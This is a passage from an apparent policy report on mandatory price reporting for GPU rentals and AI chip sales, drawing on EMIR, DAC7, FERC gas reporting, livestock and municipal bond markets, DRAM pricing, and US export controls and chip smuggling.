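A reporting threshold spares small participants the work of reporting, but the data on their trades is lost. In some markets, the EU has kept this data by shifting the work to a party better equipped to do it.

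Under the EU's original derivatives rules, both parties had to report every trade, so a food company that hedged its fuel costs had to file a report or pay its bank to do it. The 2019 EMIR Refit reform changed this for non-financial companies with small derivatives positions. Since June 2020, when such a company trades privately with an EU financial firm, the firm has reported for both of them and been legally liable for the accuracy of the reports. The company must supply any details the firm couldn't reasonably know, and it can still choose to report for itself.

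FERC, by contrast, does not let an asset manager that buys and sells gas for customers report their combined volumes on its gas form. This keeps it clear who traded what, but each customer, including the smallest companies, has to work out every year whether it is legally required to file.

The EMIR approach would be useful for compute when a small seller deals with a large customer. Suppose a start-up with 40 idle H100s sublets them to an AI lab for three months. If the start-up is below the reporting threshold, the price goes unrecorded. The rule could instead require the customer to report whenever the seller is exempt and the customer is not. The start-up should get a copy of the lab's report and be able to correct it, because the lab would otherwise have sole control over the record of their deal.

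For rentals between two small parties, the marketplace is the obvious party to report the trade. The EU already collects tax information this way. Under a 2021 directive known as DAC7, online platforms must tell tax authorities each year how much their sellers earned in each quarter. A platform leaves out anyone who made fewer than 30 sales of goods and earned no more than €2,000 from them during the year. If a seller ignores two reminders to provide its details, the platform must close the account or withhold payment.

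The small-seller exemption in DAC7 applies only to goods, so platforms must report even someone who rents out a flat for one weekend or does one paid job. This is tolerable because software compiles the reports, and each extra seller adds little work. A compute rule could go further by separating price data from hosts' identities. The marketplace would include every rental in its daily totals but identify only hosts above a certain size. The regulator could still ask for a smaller host's name if it suspected manipulation.

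| Rule | Who gets relief | Limit | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gas form | Gas traders | Purchases and sales each below 2.2 million MMBtu a year | No report |
| US electricity reports | Non-public utilities | 4 million megawatt-hours a year or less, averaged over three years | No report |
| EU energy reports | Small producers selling outside a marketplace | 10 megawatts of electricity or 20 megawatts of gas | Available to ACER on request |
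| EMIR Refit | Non-financial companies with small derivatives positions | Depends on the type of derivative | The financial firm reports |
| DAC7 | People selling goods on platforms | Fewer than 30 sales and no more than €2,000 a year | The platform leaves the seller out |

### Exempting 900 of 1,000 providers

An invented market shows what a threshold keeps and loses. A thousand providers rent out a billion GPU-hours a year.

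| Providers | Share of GPU-hours | GPU-hours | Size of the average provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large | 85% | 850 million | About 9,700 GPUs running all year |
| 90 medium | 12% | 120 million | About 150 GPUs |
| 900 small | 3% | 30 million | About 4 GPUs |

Exempting the 900 small providers would remove 90% of the reporters but only 3% of the volume. The reported average price of an H100 would barely change, because small providers supply few of them.

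But small owners may supply nearly all the consumer-grade GPUs, the gaming cards that students and independent researchers can afford. Suppose customers rent 25 million GPU-hours on these cards, 24 million from the 900 small providers and the rest from two medium companies. The exemption would remove 96% of those hours from the record. The regulator couldn't publish the other 4% either, because an average from two companies would fail the three-company test that the USDA applies to livestock prices.

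The Pearl study suggests what the public record would miss. GPU owners can earn Pearl's coins by running its mining software, and a popular version of that software came out on 15 May 2026. The median price of an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, had been about $0.15 per GPU-hour on Vast.ai for six months. Within two weeks it rose from $0.145 to $0.276. Prices for budget cards as a group rose about 38%, and the share of time they were rented out rose from 57% to 94%. H100 and H200 prices rose only about 15%.

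The study attributes the 23-point difference to mining. That assumes budget cards and H100s would otherwise have risen at the same rate, which six months of steady prices make plausible but don't prove. The size of the increases is also uncertain, since the table of average prices shows the RTX 3090 rising by 31% since Pearl's launch in March, much less than the peak suggests. Whatever the cause, a researcher who rented budget cards faced a sharp price increase that an H100 price index would mostly not have shown.

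The study could measure this only because Vast.ai publishes a price history. If three marketplaces in the invented market handle 90% of the small providers' rentals, and the same share of their consumer-card rentals, requiring those marketplaces to report would restore most of the record.

| Rule | Reporters | Share of all GPU-hours covered | Share of consumer-card hours covered |
|---|---|---|---|
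| Everybody reports | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| The 900 are exempt | 100 | 97% | 4% |
| The 900 are exempt and marketplaces report | 103 | 99.7% | 90% |

Private rentals, such as a student renting a card to a friend, would be missing from the data, but a regulator can probably do without them. It would have to apply its confidentiality tests to the hosts as well as to the marketplaces. Otherwise, it would treat three marketplaces with hundreds of independent hosts as three sellers, and might withhold a price that would reveal nothing about any of them.

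Partial coverage can be worse than it looks if the missing marketplace is the cheapest. Wong found that losing the cheapest listings distorted an index that still looked normal, so the regulator should publish each price with the share of rentals it is based on.

### Whether fixed costs still favour large firms

Opponents of reporting rules often argue that compliance costs small companies about as much as large ones, so any rule helps large companies. FERC's (2026) cost estimates for the gas market support the general point. FERC estimates that the annual form takes each of 671 companies 20 hours, or $2,060. Some companies also choose to report their deals to private index publishers, which FERC estimates costs $4,944 a year if done monthly and $102,588 if done every trading day, as only 76 companies do.

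In the invented market, those costs would be trivial for the large providers and unreasonably high for the small ones. The table is based on a price of $0.30 per GPU-hour for the average small provider and $2.50 for the others.

| Average provider | Yearly revenue | Annual report | Monthly reports | Daily reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10,000 | 21% of revenue | 49% | More than ten times revenue |
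| Medium | $3.3 million | 0.06% | 0.15% | 3% |
| Large | $212.5 million | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.05% |

A person with four graphics cards would presumably not spend 20 hours on a form, so the figures for small providers are too high. FERC's estimates have also varied, and the instructions on the gas form still give an older figure of 10 hours. But even at a tenth of the estimated cost, monthly reports would take about 5% of a small owner's revenue. The average medium provider could easily afford monthly reports, but daily ones would be a burden.

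An exemption removes most of that cost, but a host near the limit still has to count its GPU-hours and decide which rentals qualify. It might also turn away customers to stay under the limit. FERC's formula of one ten-thousandth of the market would set the limit at 100,000 GPU-hours a year, which is only 11 GPUs running all the time. If the GPUs are RTX 3090s rented at $0.20 an hour, their owner earns $20,000 a year, and one annual report would cost about 10% of that. If they are H100s at $2.60 an hour, the owner earns $260,000 and the report would cost 0.8%.

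A threshold in dollars would treat those two owners more fairly. If it were $1 million of rental revenue a year, a company just above it would spend 0.2% of its revenue on an annual report, or 0.5% on monthly reports. All 900 small providers in the example would be so far below the threshold that they would not need to count anything, while the average medium provider would be well above it. A company that grew past $1 million could have six months to prepare.

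The objection still applies indirectly when marketplaces do the reporting, because they can pass their costs on to hosts. If each of the three marketplaces in the example spent what FERC expects grid operators to spend ($8,240 to $82,400 in the first year), they would need between 0.1 and 0.9 cents per GPU-hour to cover it. For a GPU rented at 30 cents an hour, the higher figure would be a 3% charge and the lower one would be negligible. The lower figure seems more likely, because marketplaces already log every rental to bill for it.

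A rule that costs $82,400 to comply with could discourage a new marketplace with 20 hosts and little revenue, and an established platform could welcome it for that reason. The same $1 million threshold could exempt small marketplaces, based on the value of the rentals they handle. The exemption would leave out some data, but a marketplace that small would have little effect on most prices.

The regulator can reduce the cost further by supplying the software. FERC plans to let electricity sellers file reports through its website without specialist software or an outside vendor. It will also post minor changes to the reporting system at least 60 days before they take effect, with rare exceptions. One company had complained that FERC's staff sometimes added automatic checks that no order had mentioned, which caused problems for filers. A neocloud with 20 employees may have to pay a consultant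 to fix a problem that a hyperscaler can assign to one of its engineers.

Small owners can also leave the rental market. The Pearl study cites a video in which a man moves five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to mining and says they earn $220 a day. That is about $1.83 per GPU-hour, when the median rental price for cards of that class on Vast.ai was $1.07. He had reason to exaggerate, since he was telling viewers to start mining too. But the story suggests that such owners can easily switch, and a reporting form that took several hours a month might drive some away.

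The objection is therefore sound against requiring daily reports from small firms or setting a threshold as low as FERC's. It is much weaker against a rule that sets the threshold at around $1 million and has marketplaces report automatically.

### What livestock reporting did for farmers

A reporting rule can exempt small participants entirely and still be mainly for their benefit. American meat packers must report what they pay for animals if they slaughtered an average of at least 125,000 cattle or 100,000 pigs a year over the previous five years, while farmers don't have to report anything. The four largest packers buy about 85% of the country's grain-fed cattle, so their reports cover most of that market.

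The threshold for lambs is lower, at 35,000 animals a year. The USDA reduced it from 75,000 in 2016, after mergers and plant closures had left few packers. A compute regulator could similarly set a lower threshold for a chip that only small companies rent out.

The published prices seem to have linked regional markets. *Impact of Mandatory Price Reporting on Fed Cattle Market Integration* (Pendell and Schroeder, 2006) found that cattle prices in five regions moved together more closely after reporting became compulsory in 2001. A farmer in one region was then less likely to accept a price out of line with those in the other regions.

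It is less clear that farmers got better prices on average. *Oligopsony Fed Cattle Pricing* (Cai, Stiegert and Koontz, 2011) compared packers' margins before and after the change and found that packers had more power over prices afterwards. Packers could also read the reports and see roughly what their rivals were paying. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of reporting from other events in those years, including the mad cow disease case that closed many export markets in late 2003. But the finding fits the Danish concrete case, and the cattle market has about as many dominant firms as cloud computing.

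Many cattle feeders surveyed for *Cattle Feeder Perceptions of Livestock Mandatory Price Reporting* (Grunewald, Schroeder and Ward, 2004) said mandatory price reporting had not helped them as much as they had hoped.

Reporting also failed to keep farmers bargaining. In the mid-2000s, packers and farmers individually negotiated the price of about half of grain-fed cattle. By around 2020 the share was about a quarter, and most of the rest sold under formulas that often took their base price from the published reports. Formulas save small farmers the trouble of negotiating, but as their use spreads, fewer deals set the price for everyone else. The same could happen in compute if neoclouds offered start-ups contracts at the published average plus 5%. The regulator would have to exclude those contracts from the average, since their prices only reflect an earlier average.

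### What price publication did for small bond investors

American municipal bonds, which cities and states issue to borrow money, are the best-studied market in which ordinary people trade with professional dealers. Harris and Piwowar (2006), in *Secondary Trading Costs in the Municipal Bond Market*, studied every trade in the year ending October 2000, when the public could see few prices. Buying and reselling $20,000 of bonds cost an investor almost 2%, or about $400, compared with about 1% for a $200,000 trade. In the stock market, small trades were cheap. Harris and Piwowar blamed the lack of public prices for small investors' higher costs in municipal bonds.

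On 31 January 2005, dealers began to report municipal bond trades within 15 minutes, and the public could see the prices almost immediately. Schultz (2012), in *The Market for New Issues of Municipal Bonds*, found that after the change, investors who bought the same new bond paid much more similar prices, but the average markup hardly changed. *The Difference a Day Makes* (Chalmers, Liu and Wang, 2021) looked at trading more broadly and found that customers' costs fell. Both results can be right, because small investors had little access to new bonds at the price the issuing dealers offered institutions, and publishing prices didn't give them that access.

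Many small investors were still overpaying long afterwards. In *Do Municipal Bond Dealers Give Their Customers "Fair and Reasonable" Pricing?* (2023), Griffin, Hirschey and Kruger found that customers paid noticeably different prices for the same bond on the same day in trades of the same size, sometimes at the same dealer. All those prices were free on a public website, but most investors presumably never checked them, like the Chilean drivers whose local petrol stations raised their margins.

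Since May 2018, dealers have had to disclose their markup on the confirmations they send to many retail customers. Cuny, Even-Tov and Watts (2021), in *From Implicit to Explicit*, found that markups fell on trades subject to the rule compared with other trades. Griffin and colleagues found only a limited effect. Even that is encouraging, because customers see the markup only after the trade and can use it only to choose a different dealer next time.

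A compute rule could require sellers above the reporting threshold to include the latest published price range for similar rentals in any written quote to a small customer. A start-up would then see the range while it could still bargain, even if it didn't know that a public database existed. Sellers would object that no two rentals are quite alike, but they could explain the difference in the quote.

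### Whether small users would misread an average

Untrained readers might treat a published average as the fair price for whatever they rent. *AquiLLM* reports list prices for H100s from September 2026 that show how easily this could happen. Microsoft charged $6.98 an hour for a machine with one H100. AWS charged $6.88 per GPU-hour but rented H100s only in machines of eight, at $55.04 an hour. A university group that needed one H100 for 100 hours would have paid $698 to Microsoft or $5,504 to AWS. Specialist clouds listed H100s at about $2 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so the same job would have cost about $200 to $350.

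A published average price can mislead both small and large buyers. Suppose the average for one-year H100 rentals is $2.60 per chip-hour, but customers who rent eight chips usually pay about $3.00 and those who rent 500 pay about $2.25. A start-up looking for eight chips might reject a good offer of $2.85. A larger company might accept $2.60 for 500 chips and overpay by about $1.5 million over the year.

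Sellers may also exploit the national average. Griffin and colleagues found that bond dealers often set a price so that the investor's yield was just above a round figure, which made a poor deal look acceptable. A neocloud could do the same by quoting $2.59 per chip-hour for 500 chips and pointing out that this is below the average.

No study has tested how people who rent GPUs would read a published price. The bond evidence suggests that failing to look is the more common problem, but that is no reason to publish a misleading figure. The regulator can avoid most of the trouble through presentation. A start-up that wants eight H100s for a year should be able to enter those details and see something like this:

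- Half of similar rentals cost between $2.85 and $3.15 per GPU-hour.
- For eight chips over a year, that is about $200,000 to $221,000.
- The range comes from 46 rentals signed in the past four weeks.
- It covers H100 SXMs that the seller cannot take back early. Storage and data transfer cost extra.

A range shows readers that prices vary for good reasons, and it is harder for a seller to price just below a range than just below a single number. The total bill is more useful than an hourly price to somebody with a fixed grant, and it would have revealed AWS's eight-chip minimum immediately. If there are too few similar rentals to publish a range, the page should note this and show the nearest broader category, clearly labelled, so that nobody uses a price for 500 chips to estimate the price of eight.

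## Reporting chip sales, and the overlap with export controls

Unlike a rental, a sale transfers the chips themselves, and the new owner can use them, rent them out or resell them in another country. A sale report therefore has to describe the chips as well as the price. Officials who enforce export controls want much of the same information, because they want to know where advanced chips end up.

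### What a sale report should contain

*AI Token Futures Market* puts Nvidia's share of the high-end AI chip market at over 80%, although the figure comes from a 2023 source. Nvidia makes every first sale of its own chips, so an average of those prices could never pass the USDA's three-company test. Publishing them could also make it easier for Nvidia to refuse a discount, because every other customer would see the discount and ask for the same. This risk differs from the one in Danish concrete, since Nvidia has few rivals to coordinate with. A regulator should keep Nvidia's own prices confidential and publish averages from the next step in the supply chain, where Dell, Supermicro and other server makers compete.

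At that step, the chips usually come inside a server. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a computing cluster from second-hand parts, priced a new B200 by dividing the $600,000 price of an eight-chip system by eight. The result, $75,000, includes a share of the cost of the server's processors, memory, networking and case.

Dividing the price of a $600,000 system by its eight B200s gives $75,000 per chip, but if the other parts are worth $120,000, each chip costs $60,000. If more expensive memory then adds $60,000 to the system's price, the same calculation gives $82,500 per chip, a 10% rise, even though the chip's own price hasn't changed. A trade report should therefore describe the whole system and give its total price, with a separate chip price only if the invoice has one.

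| Field | What the seller reports | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact chip and version | Public |
| Quantity | Number of chips | Public, rounded for large orders |
| Condition | New, refurbished or used, with age, remaining warranty and any test results | Broad grade public |
| Price | Total paid, after discounts and credits, and any separate chip price | Public only in averages or ranges |
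| System contents | Bare chip, server or rack, with its memory, processors and networking | Type public, full list confidential |
| Seller and buyer | Company identifiers and ownership links | Confidential |
| Destination | Country and site where the buyer will install the chips | Wide region public, site confidential |
| Dates | When the parties agreed the price, and when the chips arrive | Public, to the nearest month |

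First sales, second-hand sales and leases can share this form, but each needs attention to different fields. The hard part is separating the chip's price from the server's for a new chip, recording its condition for a used one, and deciding whether the deal is actually a sale for a lease. If a company leases a server for three years and can then buy it for $1, the report should treat the deal as a sale, because the company is in effect buying the server on credit. If the company can buy the server only at its market price at the time of purchase, the deal is a rental until it does so.

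### Second-hand chips

Used chips lose value quickly and unevenly. Nvidia's V100 cost $10,000 at launch in 2018. Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for V100s in May 2024 and $170 two months later, and by March 2026 the price was $60 or less. A used H100 cost $18,500 at that point. They list a used A100 at $1,900 for the 40-gigabyte version and at $5,800 in a table that doesn't name the version, presumably the 80-gigabyte one. A report that said only "A100" could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

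From eBay listings, they fitted a formula for the price of a chip t months after its launch:

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

The term τ sets how long the chip holds its value, and a β above 1 means it loses value faster as it ages. For the V100, τ is 48.3 months and β is 2.43. For the A100, τ is 61.7 months and β is 4.66. Both curves fit the data almost perfectly.

However, the data begin only three or four years after each launch, because no bulk resale prices exist while hyperscalers are still using a chip. Extending the formula back to the chips' first three years implies that the V100 lost 39% of its value and the A100 only 8%. Those years matter most to a company lending against new GPUs, but the two curves don't give it a consistent estimate of depreciation. Compulsory reports would help only if owners sold some chips that early. Forced sales by failing neoclouds would be especially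 informative, but the reports should mark them as forced, because a liquidator in a hurry accepts a lower price.

A used chip's value also depends on its condition. Cao and colleagues tested every GPU under heavy load, removed the unsuitable ones, and kept 10% more than they needed as spares. A buyer who did the same with used H100s at $18,500 each would in effect pay $20,350 for each one in service. The other parts of a cluster can cost more than the chips. At March 2026 prices, Cao and colleagues' 128-chip cluster would have cost about $22,000, of which the GPUs made up only $7,680.

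For price reporting, the regulator could exempt people who sell a few used cards and let online marketplaces report those sales in daily totals, as with rentals.

### How the memory market gathers prices

The closest existing example of price reporting for chips is in the market for DRAM, the main working memory of computers and servers. A few manufacturers make most DRAM and sell it mainly under private contracts, which no trade-reporting law covers. Buyers and sellers rely on contract and spot prices published by DRAMeXchange, a division of the research firm TrendForce.

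A contract price is the price a manufacturer and a large customer, such as a PC maker, agree on for deliveries over a coming period. Most companies set it for two weeks to a month at a time. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* says the firm asks manufacturers, distributors and computer makers where they think prices are going, then checks the answers against its own observations of the market. It publishes the results monthly for most DRAM. Because individual prices are confidential, it gives only the highest, lowest and average, according to its *Price Information Center*. DRAMeXchange leaves out special deals with strategic customers.

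DRAM spot prices come mostly from trade among brokers, distributors and the companies that assemble chips into memory modules. About 5% to 10% of DRAM output reaches this market. DRAMeXchange updates the prices three times a day. It runs its own trading department, so it can use real transaction prices for common chips. For rarer ones, it sometimes adds bids and offers. Trading also gives the firm the same conflict of interest as GPU index publishers that broker rentals.

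Spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) reported that spot prices rose an average of 24% in July 2019. The same month, the contract price of a common 8-gigabyte product fell from $28.50 to $25.50. The spot market was too small to absorb the manufacturers' unsold stock. A public record of GPU sales that covered only quick trades between dealers could be just as misleading about the price of a large order.

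### What the memory shortage showed

Demand from AI data centres pushed DRAM prices up from late 2025, much faster than TrendForce had forecast. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reported in October that TrendForce had raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in ordinary DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, but prices rose 45–50%. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported a forecast increase of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026, which TrendForce raised to 90–95% within two months.

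Wrong forecasts don't make the recorded prices wrong. But if a forecast draws on sellers' expectations and is published while they are still negotiating, it might also help them settle on a price increase. A government price record should include only completed deals to avoid that risk.

Recorded contract prices can also rise faster than the prices manufacturers receive. Contract prices for DRAM, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes into AI chips, rose 50–55% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The average price received rose by only about 40% at Samsung, around 25% at SK Hynix and 17% at Micron, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce explains that Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier, and that SK Hynix sold more HBM, whose contract prices change less. The special deals missing from the survey may account for some of the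 remaining gap. Because prices can reflect earlier negotiations, as Micron's did, sale reports need to include the signing date, as rental reports do.

By late 2026, long-term agreements had made the average DRAM contract price harder to interpret. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reports that such agreements capped the price of nearly half of all purchases. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM contract prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter. If the average rises by 12% while caps hold half of purchases to a 5% increase, buyers without a cap pay about 19% more. A start-up without a cap that budgeted for 12% would run short, so a public record should separate new prices from those capped by older agreements.

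The DRAM survey shows that a private firm can produce regular contract prices in a market with three large sellers and no reporting law. This is possible partly because many buyers order the same standard products every month. AI chips change every two years, come inside different servers and have one dominant supplier, so a similar survey would have fewer comparable deals.

### Price fixing in memory chips

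DRAM makers fixed prices from July 1998 to June 2002. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) describes how they shared secret information, mostly one to one, about what they would charge large computer makers. The Commission fined the cartel's members €331 million in total but did not fine Micron, which had exposed the cartel. The US Department of Justice's *Information* (2005) charged Samsung with taking part from April 1999. Samsung paid a $300 million fine, and Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid $185 million.

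A public list of individual chip sales might give a similar cartel the information it needs, which is a strong reason to publish only averages or ranges.

In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging that they had coordinated to cut production and move capacity to HBM. Infobae's *Una jueza dejó avanzar la demanda contra Samsung, SK Hynix y Micron* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that prices rose almost 700%, while Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* gives 500%. The companies, which had over 91% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, say that each acted in its own interest.

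On 14 November, Judge Noël Wise let the case proceed without deciding whether the companies had colluded. Wise gave weight to the claim that SK Hynix and Micron had started the riskiest cuts, which would have been hard to reverse if the others hadn't followed.

Price data can't distinguish a real shortage from an agreement to restrict supply, because both raise prices. Figures on output, spare capacity and unfilled orders would be more useful, so a regulator that wants to detect abuse in AI chip sales should collect them from manufacturers along with prices.

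### What export rules require

To enforce export controls, the US government needs to know who holds a chip, where it is and, increasingly, who is using it remotely.

American exporters must already tell the government the value, quantity, buyer and destination of goods that need a licence, and of most other goods worth more than $2,500, before shipping them. The Census Bureau publishes totals from these filings, and enforcement officials can use the individual records. But a resale between two foreign companies normally produces no such filing.

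Advanced AI chips fall under export control number 3A090, and companies need a licence to ship them to China. These controls apply no matter who owns the chips. Herman (2026), in *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets*, points out that a fund investing in GPUs would be dealing in controlled technology, and proposes linking the fund's customer checks to screening for how the chips will be used.

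Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has also covered some uses of chips that are already abroad. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that exporters need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. A data centre operator can also need a licence if it starts supplying such a company with computing power from covered chips it already has. A neocloud in Malaysia could therefore need an American licence for a rental, even if no chips move.

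To comply with export controls, a neocloud has to know who its customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, but they would not have to report rental prices. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, which still appears to be only a proposal.

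Congress is considering several further measures. On 3 December, three of them cleared the last obstacle to inclusion in the final annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. One of the three, the Match Act, covers chipmaking equipment and has little bearing on chip sales.

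| Measure | What it requires or would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce data-centre rule | Licences for some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force |
| Cloud customer-identification rule | Identity checks on foreign customers, and reports of some AI training | Proposed in 2024, apparently not final |
| Chip Security Act | Location checks on exported chips, and reports of suspected diversion | In the planned defence bill |
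| AI Overwatch Act | At least 30 days' notice to Congress before Commerce approves certain exports, so that Congress can block them | In the planned defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power for Commerce to require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Rewards for whistleblowers of 10% to 30% of the fines | Passed by the Senate |

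The 30-day notice comes from the AI Overwatch Act as introduced. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House later added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. If those provisions remain in the final version, the Act will affect rentals as well as sales.

### The evidence on smuggling

Chip smuggling often starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald, who researches export controls at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

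Several investigations suggest that the smuggling trade is large. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* finding that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. That would have bought roughly 31,000 H100s at their 2024 list price of about $32,000. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

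None of these figures estimates the total. Journalists and prosecutors can count only what they find, charges are not convictions, and Rounds was promoting a bill. But the separate investigations agree on the basic method, which means a sale report would accurately record the lawful export to Malaysia but miss the illegal one that followed.

### Location checks and chip registries

The Chip Security Act is meant to detect that second shipment. As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The bill did not specify the technology.

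In one method, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A smuggler could slow the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so its reply to a server there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

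Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It can't locate a disconnected chip, although a long period without a response would be suspicious. It also can't detect when a Chinese company remotely rents a chip that stays in Malaysia.

To tell which missing reports matter, officials need a list of where every chip should be. Several researchers, including Grunewald, have proposed a registry. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first owner, and owners would report every later transfer. Inspectors would then check data centres for randomly chosen serial numbers. If an owner had secretly sold 200 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who looked for 150 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^150).

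A registry doesn't need prices, but it must include events that aren't sales, such as thefts, scrapping and moves between an owner's sites. It can also leave out gaming cards and older chips that export rules don't control. A price record should cover those chips because students and small companies buy them.

### One system or two

The best argument for combining price reports with a registry is that each could reveal problems in the other. Suppose a two-month-old company in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s at 40% above the market price, then never registers a site for them or reports a rental. A price regulator might dismiss the price as an outlier, but an export official who saw the whole record would probably send an inspector.

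The two systems also need much of the same information: the chip's model, the quantity, the seller, the buyer and the destination. A seller could enter these details once for both. American electricity sellers spend an average of about $8,000 a year on their quarterly reports, so the saving would probably be small for a large company selling $600,000 servers. The saving would matter more to a small dealer in used chips.

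Combining the systems would put more secrets in one place. A list of serial numbers and sites shows where the largest clusters are, which would interest thieves and foreign intelligence agencies. The statisticians who prepare averages, and perhaps outside researchers, need access to the price record, but they don't need the addresses of data centres.

The deadlines also differ. Export officials need to know the buyer and destination before a chip leaves the country, and a registry is little use if transfers appear in it months late. Price reports can wait a week or more, until the parties have settled credits and final quantities. If one form covered both, sellers would either guess the price to meet the earlier deadline or delay the information that enforcement officials need.

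Misreporting is a more serious problem. Smugglers will lie about destinations under any system, but in a combined one they would also have to invent plausible prices for sales that never happened, and those prices could end up in the public averages. An honest dealer who has sold 20 used GPUs to a stranger may not mind reporting the price, but might leave the sale out if the same form could start an export investigation.

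Separate reporting systems make it easier for a company to lie by giving one price to customs and another to the price regulator. A shared transaction number would let officials compare the two prices.

On balance, two databases with common codes for chips, companies and transactions look better than one. The export agency could routinely receive the quantities and buyers of controlled chips from the price database, and request the price of a particular sale when it had reason to investigate. The price regulator would never receive serial numbers or sites. It should be able to leave sales under investigation out of its averages without announcing why.

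If Congress passes the Chip Security Act with the 180-day deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have to specify by about the middle of 2027 which chips need location checks. It could publish a code for each of those chips at the same time, and a later price-reporting rule could use the same codes.

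## Checking the reports and testing whether the rule works

A seller can misreport a rental by accident or because it profits from a false price. Software can catch many accidental errors. Deliberate misreports are harder to find, and some of the best evidence about them comes from the American natural gas market of the early 2000s, where traders reported invented deals to move price indexes.

### False reports in the gas market

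Gas traders voluntarily reported their deals to trade publications, mainly *Gas Daily* and *Inside FERC*, which used the reports to calculate price indexes. FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets*, a staff report on the western energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, calls false reporting "epidemic". Five large trading companies (Williams, Dynegy, AEP, CMS and El Paso Merchant Energy) admitted that their employees had sent false data. The employees had made up trades, left out real ones, inflated volumes and changed prices.

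Some traders wanted to raise the value of contracts tied to an index, and others wanted to attract business by making the market look busier than it was. Companies that sold electricity in California had a further reason, because gas prices helped set the price of power there. Many traders said people in the industry did this openly. Some believed the publications could recognise and ignore invented trades, but FERC's staff could not confirm this.

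CFTC's *Dynegy Marketing & Trade and West Coast Power LLC Pay $5 Million* (2002) describes how Dynegy also arranged for West Coast Power to pose as the other party to its invented trades, so that the publications would accept them. West Coast Power was a joint venture between Dynegy and NRG Energy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dynegy to Settle Futures Probe for $5 Million*.

Larger penalties followed, starting three months later with the one announced in CFTC's *El Paso Trading Unit Agrees to Pay $20 Million* (2003). The CFTC (2004) then fined Aquila Merchant Services $26.5 million. American Electric Power paid the CFTC $30 million, part of $81 million that the federal government collected in that case, according to CFTC's *Enforcement Actions*. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted $305 million in CFTC fines for attempted manipulation of gas prices between 2001 and 2005. Many of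 these cases did not start with routine surveillance by the CFTC or the futures exchange, because the false reports went to publishers. A compute regulator that watched only GPU futures would also miss false reports sent to publishers.

In July 2003 FERC set standards for companies that report gas and electricity prices and for the publishers that use those reports. FERC (2003) expected companies of every size to report only genuine deals with unaffiliated companies. A department independent of the traders had to send the data, and the company had to keep its records. Publishers had to match purchases with sales, ask about discrepancies, correct serious errors publicly and undergo an independent audit every year. A company that followed the standards gained a legal presumption that it had reported in good faith. FERC's *Order Regarding Future Monitoring of Voluntary Price Formation* (2004)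 found that ten publishers met the standards fully or substantially.

But reporting stayed voluntary. It recovered at first, then fell by an estimated 58% between 2010 and 2020 (FERC, 2022). Over the same years, the share of gas that traded at index-linked prices rose from 68% to 82%, so fewer reported deals set the price of more gas. FERC responded by making reporting easier. Companies can now report only their next-day or only their next-month deals, and can audit themselves every two years instead of annually. Two groups representing industrial gas users expected this to increase reporting only modestly.

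A compute rule could copy the separate reporting department and the protection for honest mistakes. A legal duty to report would deal with companies that stop reporting, but it wouldn't stop neoclouds and their customers from moving to index-linked contracts.

### Checks on each report

The easiest check is an automatic test of the report's format. The repository should reject a report that leaves out the chip version, puts the end date before the start date or contains arithmetic that doesn't add up. Harbour Biotech's contract covers 64 chips for 8,760 hours, which is 560,640 GPU-hours, so a report of 56,064 must have lost a digit. But if Northgate misreports a price of $2.60 per GPU-hour as $3.40 and calculates the total from the wrong price, the report passes.

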